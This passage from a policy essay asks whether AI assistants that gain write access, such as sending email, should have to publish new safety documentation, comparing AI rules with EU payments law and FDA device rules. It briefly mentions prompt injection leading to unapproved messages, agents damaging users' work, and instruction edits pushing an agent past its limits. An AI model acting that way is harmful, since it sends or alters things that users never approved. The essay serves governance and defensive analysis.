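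An older California law on training data applies more broadly. It covers AI systems and services as well as models, and it treats an update that materially changes what the service does as a substantial modification. Giving an assistant the power to send email probably qualifies. But the law requires the developer to publish a description of its training data, which the send function doesn't change, so the developer could comply in full without mentioning email.

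New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it requires nothing of the developer in December 2026. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, and it will probably raise the same question about modified models.

### Which triggers fire

None of these rules clearly requires the developer to tell the public how it tested the send function.

| Rule | What sets it off | Does the send function? | What the developer would have to produce |
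|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A significant new feature that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Probably not, unless the safeguards relied on the model having no way to send anything | An internal review, with public results only for "major deployments" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | An integration that materially increases systemic risk | Unclear | An updated report for the AI Office |
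| EU Code, immediate update | New tools or integrations that materially undermine the case for accepting the risk | Unclear | A full assessment and an updated report for the AI Office before release |
| EU Code, six-monthly update | Any change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Probably yes, unless another exemption applies | An updated report for the AI Office |
| EU Code, integration records | A change in how the model fits into AI systems | Yes | A private record, available to the AI Office on request |
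| California's SB 53 | A substantially modified model | Probably not | A public transparency report |
| California's training-data law | An update that materially changes what a service does | Probably yes | A public description of training data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | No | Nothing yet |

In most of these cases, the developer is the first to decide whether a feature is significant, a change is material or a modification is substantial. An outsider who disagrees may not know that anyone considered the question.

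The test case also assumed the kind of developer these rules were written for. A smaller company that adds a send function to an assistant built on someone else's model would generally fall outside the frontier-model rules, because it doesn't develop the model. The Code calls for model developers to cooperate with companies that build on their models, but it requires those developers to describe outside integrations only as far as they know about them.

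### What developers publish about agents

Developers can publish more than the rules require. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do. It covers 30 widely used or commercially important agents and records 45 kinds of information about each, as of December 31, 2025. Each agent had to have write access to a computer and be able to choose its own tools, so the results describe what developers publish about products that can already act.

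| Finding | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Agent-specific system card | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Capability benchmark results reported | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying models. One case study in the paper counts only two such cards, but the main findings name all four. Most of the other products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Their developers can point to the model's card, but that card won't cover the tools and permissions the product adds.

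Staufer and colleagues recorded only information about the agent itself, so they didn't count a detailed card for the underlying model. This makes the figures look worse than they would in an index of models, but it is the right choice for judging whether users can learn what happens when a model gains new powers.

The gaps were largest in products for businesses. Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and for business agents the researchers found no public information on 66% of these fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Business platforms tend to publish security certificates instead of test results. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm test whether attackers could break into its Breeze agents, but gave no details of the methods or findings. These agents can also run without approval when triggered by an event, such as a change in the data.

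Perplexity's Comet browser was among the most autonomous systems in the index, yet it had no published safety evaluation and no documented outside testing. Perplexity has published research on prompt injection, but not test results for Comet itself.

A developer may have done testing without publishing a document about it. The researchers used public information and didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Companies with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them then, though some may have had legal or commercial reasons not to. The sample also favours large companies and popular products, so it can't show what smaller developers do.

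Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their figures show that few developers publish safety results for products that can act. But the index describes each product at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether new write access by itself leads a developer to publish anything.

### How connectors gained write access

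In the first half of 2025, custom connectors in ChatGPT could only search for and fetch information. On September 10, 2025, OpenAI introduced a developer mode in which connectors could also use tools that write data. In the documentation, OpenAI called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and warned about prompt injection and mistaken changes to data, but did not say how often these problems occurred.

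Anthropic made a similar move in spring 2025. On April 15, it let Claude search users' Gmail, calendars and documents. On May 1, it announced Integrations in a blog post. Integrations connected Claude to outside services through MCP and let it take actions such as creating tasks in the project tracker Jira. Claude's connectors as a group had gone from reading to writing in just over two weeks, though the Gmail connector still couldn't send email.

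Several of OpenAI's other launches, already described, fit into the same comparison.

| Date | What changed | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2025 | Other companies could use Operator's model, including outside a browser | A new section in the existing system card |
| May 1, 2025 | Claude could act in outside services through Integrations | A blog post |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT gained an agent that could act in a browser | A system card |
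| September 10, 2025 | Custom ChatGPT connectors could use tools that write | A documentation page with warnings |
| Not dated | ChatGPT's Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps gained write access | A forum post advising administrators to review permissions |
| August 25, 2026 | ChatGPT Work could act on some sites that require a login | A release note |

In this small, hand-picked set, launches built around a particular model came with new safety results, while changes to connectors came with instructions and warnings. This could be because companies already have a process for releasing models that includes test results and a model card, whereas a product team can switch on a connector's new permission without going through that process.

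The March 2025 launch shows that OpenAI can handle a change in powers by adding a section on the new risks instead of writing a new card. A send function for an email connector would need a similar addition, perhaps a shorter one.

The July 2025 card also became less accurate as the product changed. OpenAI tested the agent when its connectors were read-only, so the card's results can't show how reliably a model asks for approval when it can send a message with a single tool call.

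## Should write access by itself require new documentation?

In late 2026, a developer can announce in a release note that its email connector can now send messages, without publishing any test results. One simple remedy would be to require developers to publish a new or updated safety document before release whenever they give a feature write access for the first time, whatever the feature does with that access.

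### The argument in four premises

The case for such a rule runs as follows:

1. Write access lets an assistant's errors, and attacks on it, take effect without a person carrying them out.
2. The developer's earlier safety documents did not test for this.
3. People outside the company can't judge the new risk without a document.
4. The line between read-only and write access is clear enough to apply before launch.

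If all four are true, crossing the line should oblige the developer to publish.

This argument is reconstructed from proposals that each contain part of it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) come closest to the full argument in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They want documentation to separate read-only inspection from several kinds of action: reversible local edits, messages to outsiders, financial transactions, actions that carry a person's identity, and changes that are hard to reverse. For each kind, the developer would state what permission the agent needs, what the signs of risk are, when someone can still stop it, and how to recover. Their proposal covers what the documentation should contain, but not which event should require a developer to write it.

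Other proposals treat a change in an agent's tools or capabilities as a reason to check the agent again. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists changes to a tool's interface among the reasons to re-evaluate an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests renewing an agent's authorisation after a significant change in capability, because the approved scope no longer describes the running agent. IMDA suggests that organisations could review an agent when they modify its tools. None of these checks has to produce a public document, so the requirement to publish is the new part of the rule.

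### Read-only features also do harm

Read-only features can be dangerous too, which is a problem for the first premise. An assistant that misreads a patient's record may suggest the wrong dose to a doctor, and one that fetches a web page can leak a bank balance by including it in the page's address.

In the first case, the doctor still has to prescribe the dose and may notice the mistake. The premise is about losing that step, so the example doesn't refute it. The leaked bank balance is a better counterexample because the harm happens without anyone acting on what the assistant read. Someone defending the rule can add a second trigger for such leaks, but then has to accept that write access alone isn't enough.

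### Earlier tests may already cover the new power

OpenAI already tests whether its models ask before they send high-stakes messages. If it adds a send function to an email connector, it can reasonably argue that those tests cover the new function. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly expects to reuse many safeguards against severe risks, so that most deployments need few new ones and little extra stress-testing.

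An old result applies to a new feature only if the feature works in roughly the same way. An agent in a browser needs several steps to send a message, while a connector needs one tool call, which the user may have exempted from approval. Staufer and colleagues argue that an agent's safety-relevant behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. They warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documents about the model alone may get "false assurance".

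The second premise is therefore true of only some launches. The rule can allow for this by letting the developer cite an earlier test and explain why it still applies. The explanation might take a paragraph, and outsiders could then dispute it.

### Whether outsiders need the document, or would read it

Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public sources on agents, including 46 research papers, to find out how much a reader could learn about an agent's actions.

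| What a reader could learn | Sources that made it clear, of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent acts through tools | 40 |
| What record its actions leave | 37 |
| Where someone can stop it | 6 |
| Whether an independent check exists | 4 |
| How to recover from a mistake | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

The sources were chosen for their technical detail, so ordinary product pages may be even less informative. But research papers have little reason to explain how a customer can complain, which partly accounts for the low figures at the bottom.

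Outsiders can also learn some things by experiment. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers opened new accounts and went through the permission settings of commercial agents. They set Claude's Gmail connector to require approval before creating a draft, but Claude's log recorded the request as needing no approval. Anyone with an account could have discovered this, so the third premise is too strong. Still, one trial can't show how often a setting fails, and outsiders can't see a developer's own test results or incident reports.

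If a company publishes a notice for every trivial new capability, outsiders may not read the few they need. Similarly, users learn to click "Allow" automatically when an assistant asks permission for everything.

A document can still be useful if very few people read it, such as when one security team reads it and leaves the feature switched off for 20,000 employees. Having to report a test result also gives the developer's staff a reason to run the test, even if nobody reads the report. The rule would have to require numbers, though, because staff could otherwise skip the test and fill the page with stock phrases.

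### Split launches and convenient labels

The fourth premise is the strongest, but developers could get around a badly worded rule. Suppose the rule applies only when a feature first gains write access. In March, a developer lets its email connector save drafts and publishes a short document about drafts. In June, it lets the connector send them. The connector has had write access since March, so the rule doesn't require the developer to publish anything about the June change.

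The wording matters even more if the rule applies to whole products. ChatGPT has been able to act on websites since July 2025, so a rule that applies only when a product first gains write access would never apply to it again.

Counting each new kind of write action closes this gap. Comparing the feature with the last published document instead of the last release also closes it, because the changes from small launches then add up.

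A developer might also try to avoid documentation by relabelling a feature, for example by offering "smart drafts" that send themselves after an hour unless the user cancels. The label could exempt the feature under a rule that excludes drafts, but not under one that covers every write, because saving a draft is a write. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of updates to personal agents, treats preparing a draft and sending a message as different outcomes, and compares what the tools did with what the assistant reported. A reviewer could use the same method to check whether the message stays in drafts or reaches the recipient.

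### Frequent releases and small developers

Suppose documenting each write action takes one person three days, including the tests, and a developer adds 30 write actions a year. The documentation would take 90 days, about 40% of one person's working year. That is about a tenth of the total working time at a company with four employees, but a negligible share at one with 4,000.

Letting small developers cite another company's test results would be better than exempting them from documentation. An exemption would be simple, but a four-person company's assistant can delete a customer's database as thoroughly as a large company's can. The company that trains the model could publish tests for each class of action, such as sending messages or buying goods. A small developer that builds on the model could then cite those tests and describe only its own tools, gates and settings. This depends on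 the model's developer publishing tests that resemble what its customers build.

Frequent releases are also a problem for large developers. OpenAI tests its models with automated evaluations that can keep up with a faster schedule, and with occasional deeper studies. It could do the same for new actions, running a standard set of confirmation tests on each one and publishing the results for minor actions together every quarter.

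Developers would also need a way to decide which changes count. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares what an agent may do before and after a change, and sorts the change into one of three groups:

- It has no bearing on the agent's authorisation.
- It has a bearing, but leaves the agent's effective authority as it was.
- It alters that authority.

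Under this method, new colours in the settings menu would go in the first group. Moving a connector to a new server with the same permissions would probably go in the second, and adding a send function in the third. The paper is about authorising agents inside an organisation, but the comparison would work for public documents too.

IMDA instead grades changes by risk. It suggests a lighter review for small refinements to an agent's prompt, and perhaps a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy. A rule based only on write access would not catch a change of model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 at avoiding damage to users' work, although both could edit the same files.

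### Four rules applied to six features

A trigger could cover only some writes, or cover other changes as well. The table compares four versions. For the last column, suppose the developer's latest document lists what the assistant can read (email, calendars and files) and states that the assistant can't change anything.

| New feature | Any write access | Only irreversible writes | Only writes above a severity level | Any change that makes the last document untrue |
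|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding calendar entries | Yes | No, unless it invites guests | Usually no | Yes |
| Saving email drafts | Yes | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Sending email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buying with a spending cap | Yes | Usually no, if refunds are available | Depends on the cap | Yes |
| Permanent file deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only access to medical records | No | No | No | Yes, if the list was meant to be complete |

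A rule that requires new documentation for any write access would cover a feature that only saves drafts and miss one that only reads medical records. Allowing a very short document would make the requirement a small burden for the drafting feature, but only a separate trigger could cover the one that reads medical records.

Limiting the rule to irreversible writes would exempt drafts and private calendar entries, which seems right. But it would also exempt capped purchases, where small losses can add up across a million users, and serious changes that someone can reverse, such as switching off a clinic's booking system. Developers would have to rely on reversibility labels, which even trained reviewers often disagree about. The rule would usefully encourage developers to replace permanent deletion with a trash folder, because they could then avoid the paperwork.

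A severity level comes closer to what people worry about, but it is hard to set because the same email feature can send a birthday greeting or a payroll list. The developer would have to grade the worst plausible case. A regulator could help by specifying a short list of outcomes, such as disclosing personal data, destroying the only copy of a file, or costing the user more than $500. The thresholds in current laws on catastrophic risk are far too high to use here.

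Context can also raise the severity of an apparently harmless write. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes an agent that turns doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. The agent can read patient data and write only to draft notes, yet it falls in the paper's "Critical" tier, and a doctor reviews every note during the first stage of use. An exemption for all drafts would wrongly include this agent.

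Only the fourth rule covers medical records. It can also cover changes that involve no new access. In *Safe Personal RSI*, researchers edited a personal agent's instructions to put pressure on its limits. One edit encouraged the agent to accept reasonable offers. A stronger one pushed it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions. An edit like that could make a published confirmation score badly wrong without changing any permissions.

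But the fourth rule depends on how precise the last document was. If a developer has published only that its assistant "helps with email", almost no later change to the assistant will make that statement untrue. A developer that lists every action will have to update its document much more often. Developers therefore benefit from being vague unless the rule also sets a minimum standard for the first document.

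A combination would work better than any of the four alone. Every developer would publish a list of what its assistant can do and which data it can read, and would update the list before a change made it inaccurate. Any new kind of write access would automatically count as such a change, which would avoid disputes over whether the list needed updating. The greater the expected harm from a change, the more the developer would have to publish beyond the list. Creating calendar entries might need only one new line in the list, while sending email, permanently deleting data and accessing medical records would also need test results.

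### EU payments law: reading accounts and starting payments

EU payments law already sets requirements based on the type of access a firm has. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2, covers firms that connect to people's bank accounts. An account information service reads the accounts, for example to show balances from three banks on one screen. A payment initiation service starts payments from them. The requirements below come from the January 2025 consolidated text (European Union, 2025).

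| | Reading accounts | Starting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Registration | Authorisation |
| Minimum starting capital | None | €50,000 |
| What the insurance must cover | Unauthorised or fraudulent access to account data, or use of it | Liability for payments, such as unauthorised or faulty ones |
| How authorities measure size when setting the insurance | Number of clients | Value of the payments the firm starts |

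The lighter treatment applies only to firms that read data and do nothing else. A budgeting app that wants to add a "pay this bill" button must get authorisation before it offers the service, and the authority has three months to decide after receiving a complete application. This requirement is very similar to the proposed rule for assistants, but it has a stronger consequence.

Firms that only read accounts must still describe their security measures when they apply, and they must hold insurance against misuse of the data. The law measures their size by the number of clients, which makes sense because a leak harms people whether or not any money moves. So the directive doesn't support exempting read-only features from all duties.

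The law is about to change. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted the replacement rules on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Member states will have 21 months after publication to put the new directive into national law, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Firms that read accounts are "currently required only to register", according to the law firm Freshfields.

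PSD2 shows that lawmakers can distinguish reading from acting before a service launches and impose a heavier duty on acting. The distinction works well there because a "write" always starts a payment, the possible loss is a sum of money, and the law already sets out who has to repay it. An assistant's writes range from saving a draft to deleting a company database, so a regulator can infer much less about the harm from the same distinction.

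PSD2 also controls permission to operate for firms, which cross its threshold once, whereas the proposed rule for assistants requires only publication and covers features that change every month. For later changes, PSD2 uses a different test, in Article 16, which requires an authorised firm to inform the authority when a change affects the accuracy of the information it supplied. This is the fourth rule in the table, and it works because Article 5 specifies in detail what the firm must first supply.

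The part of PSD2 that would transfer most easily to assistants may be its public register, which lists the services each authorised firm is allowed to provide. Customers don't have to read a long report to find out whether a firm is allowed to start payments, because they can look it up in the register.

### US medical devices: when a change needs a new submission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a change to a medical device requires a new filing mainly by the change's possible consequences. Before selling a moderate-risk device, a manufacturer usually files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Federal regulations require a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use (21 CFR 807.81).

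Under FDA guidance from 2017, a manufacturer deciding whether a software change needs a new submission asks whether the change creates a risk of significant harm that the existing device doesn't control, whether it calls for a new safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect how the device performs its clinical task. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no submission. When a manufacturer decides that it doesn't have to file, it keeps a record of its reasons.

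An app that shows glucose readings from a sensor would almost certainly need a new submission if the manufacturer let it adjust an insulin pump, because a wrong dose can kill. Letting the app save the user's colour scheme to an online account also adds write access, but would almost certainly not need a submission. A new formula for calculating the displayed reading might need one, even though the app would still only display it. A rule that required a submission whenever an app gained write access would therefore include the colour scheme unnecessarily and could miss the formula.

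Access does matter elsewhere in the rules, where it helps determine which products the FDA supervises. Software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays device data "without controlling or altering the functions or parameters of any connected medical devices" generally falls outside device regulation. The FDA uses possible harm, however, to decide which changes it wants reported.

The FDA also has a partial solution for frequent releases. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. An assistant developer could similarly publish its tests and pass marks in advance, then add connectors that meet them.

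The comparison with medical devices has limits. A device has a stated purpose, so engineers can ask whether a change affects that purpose. A general assistant might both book tables and edit contracts, which makes it much harder to judge whether a change would "significantly affect safety." The FDA also reviews submissions before a device goes on sale and aims to decide most of them within 90 days, while assistant developers sometimes release features every week.

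Like AI developers under most current rules, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a change is significant, but an FDA inspector can later ask to see the reasons. If assistant developers had to keep similar records, someone could at least check their reasons for not publishing new documentation.

### What a short supplement could contain

A supplement of a page or two would be enough for most new powers. The example below covers an email connector that gains a send function, and all its figures are invented.

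| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| New actions | Sends email from the user's account to up to 50 recipients at once |
| Data it can use | The whole mailbox, including attachments |
| Reversibility | The user can cancel for 30 seconds; after that, nobody can recall the message |
| Gate | The model asks before it writes to a new recipient; the user can switch this off |
| Confirmation recall | Asked in 485 of 500 cases where it should have (97%) |
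| Needless questions | Asked at 60 of 1,000 steps that needed no approval (6%) |
| Attacks | Planted instructions led to an unapproved message in 4 of 200 tests |
| Known failures | Sometimes picks the wrong person when two contacts share a first name |
| Valid for | The named model and settings, as tested in November 2026 |
| Complaints | An address for people who receive a message they shouldn't have |

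Parts of this documentation already exist. IMDA describes how Workday, a business software company, gives users factsheets listing what its AI agents can do, such as summarising candidates' profiles, and what they can't do, such as deciding whom to hire. The test results are the main addition.

The number of tests matters as much as the score. A developer that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% needs about 300 tests with no failures. An agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Nobody should expect that much testing for a drafting function.

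The last row of the table reflects Shi and DiFranzo's concern that a person harmed by an agent's mistake may never have used the agent, and so can't look up what it did or ask for a correction in its settings. They recommend giving each action an identifier that such a person can quote. They also want developers to admit when recovery is impossible and to strengthen the check before the action in those cases.

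Security teams may object to a supplement like this because they fear that a list of known failures will help attackers. That concern is reasonable for unfixed weaknesses, so the developer could publish the type of failure and its rate, and hold back the working attack until it has a fix. Company lawyers may worry that a customer will quote the list in court. This objection is harder to answer, because a nervous lawyer can reword "picks the wrong person" as "may occasionally produce unexpected results". A required format with numbers would limit such vague wording but probably not prevent it.

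Product managers may object to the delay. If the tests are automated and the developer runs them anyway, writing up the results should take hours, but a team that has never tested its send function would have to start testing it, which is partly the purpose of the rule. Small developers have a stronger objection, because measuring recall takes far more work than filling in the rest of the table. They should be able to cite the model developer's figures for ordinary actions.

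Consumer groups and outside researchers, on the other side, are likely to object that the developer chooses its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol looked more cautious with payments in one of OpenAI's tests than in a harder one, and a developer free to choose would publish the better result. The developer could respond by publishing a sample of the test cases with the score, so that readers can see how difficult they were, and by letting outsiders run the same test on their own cases.
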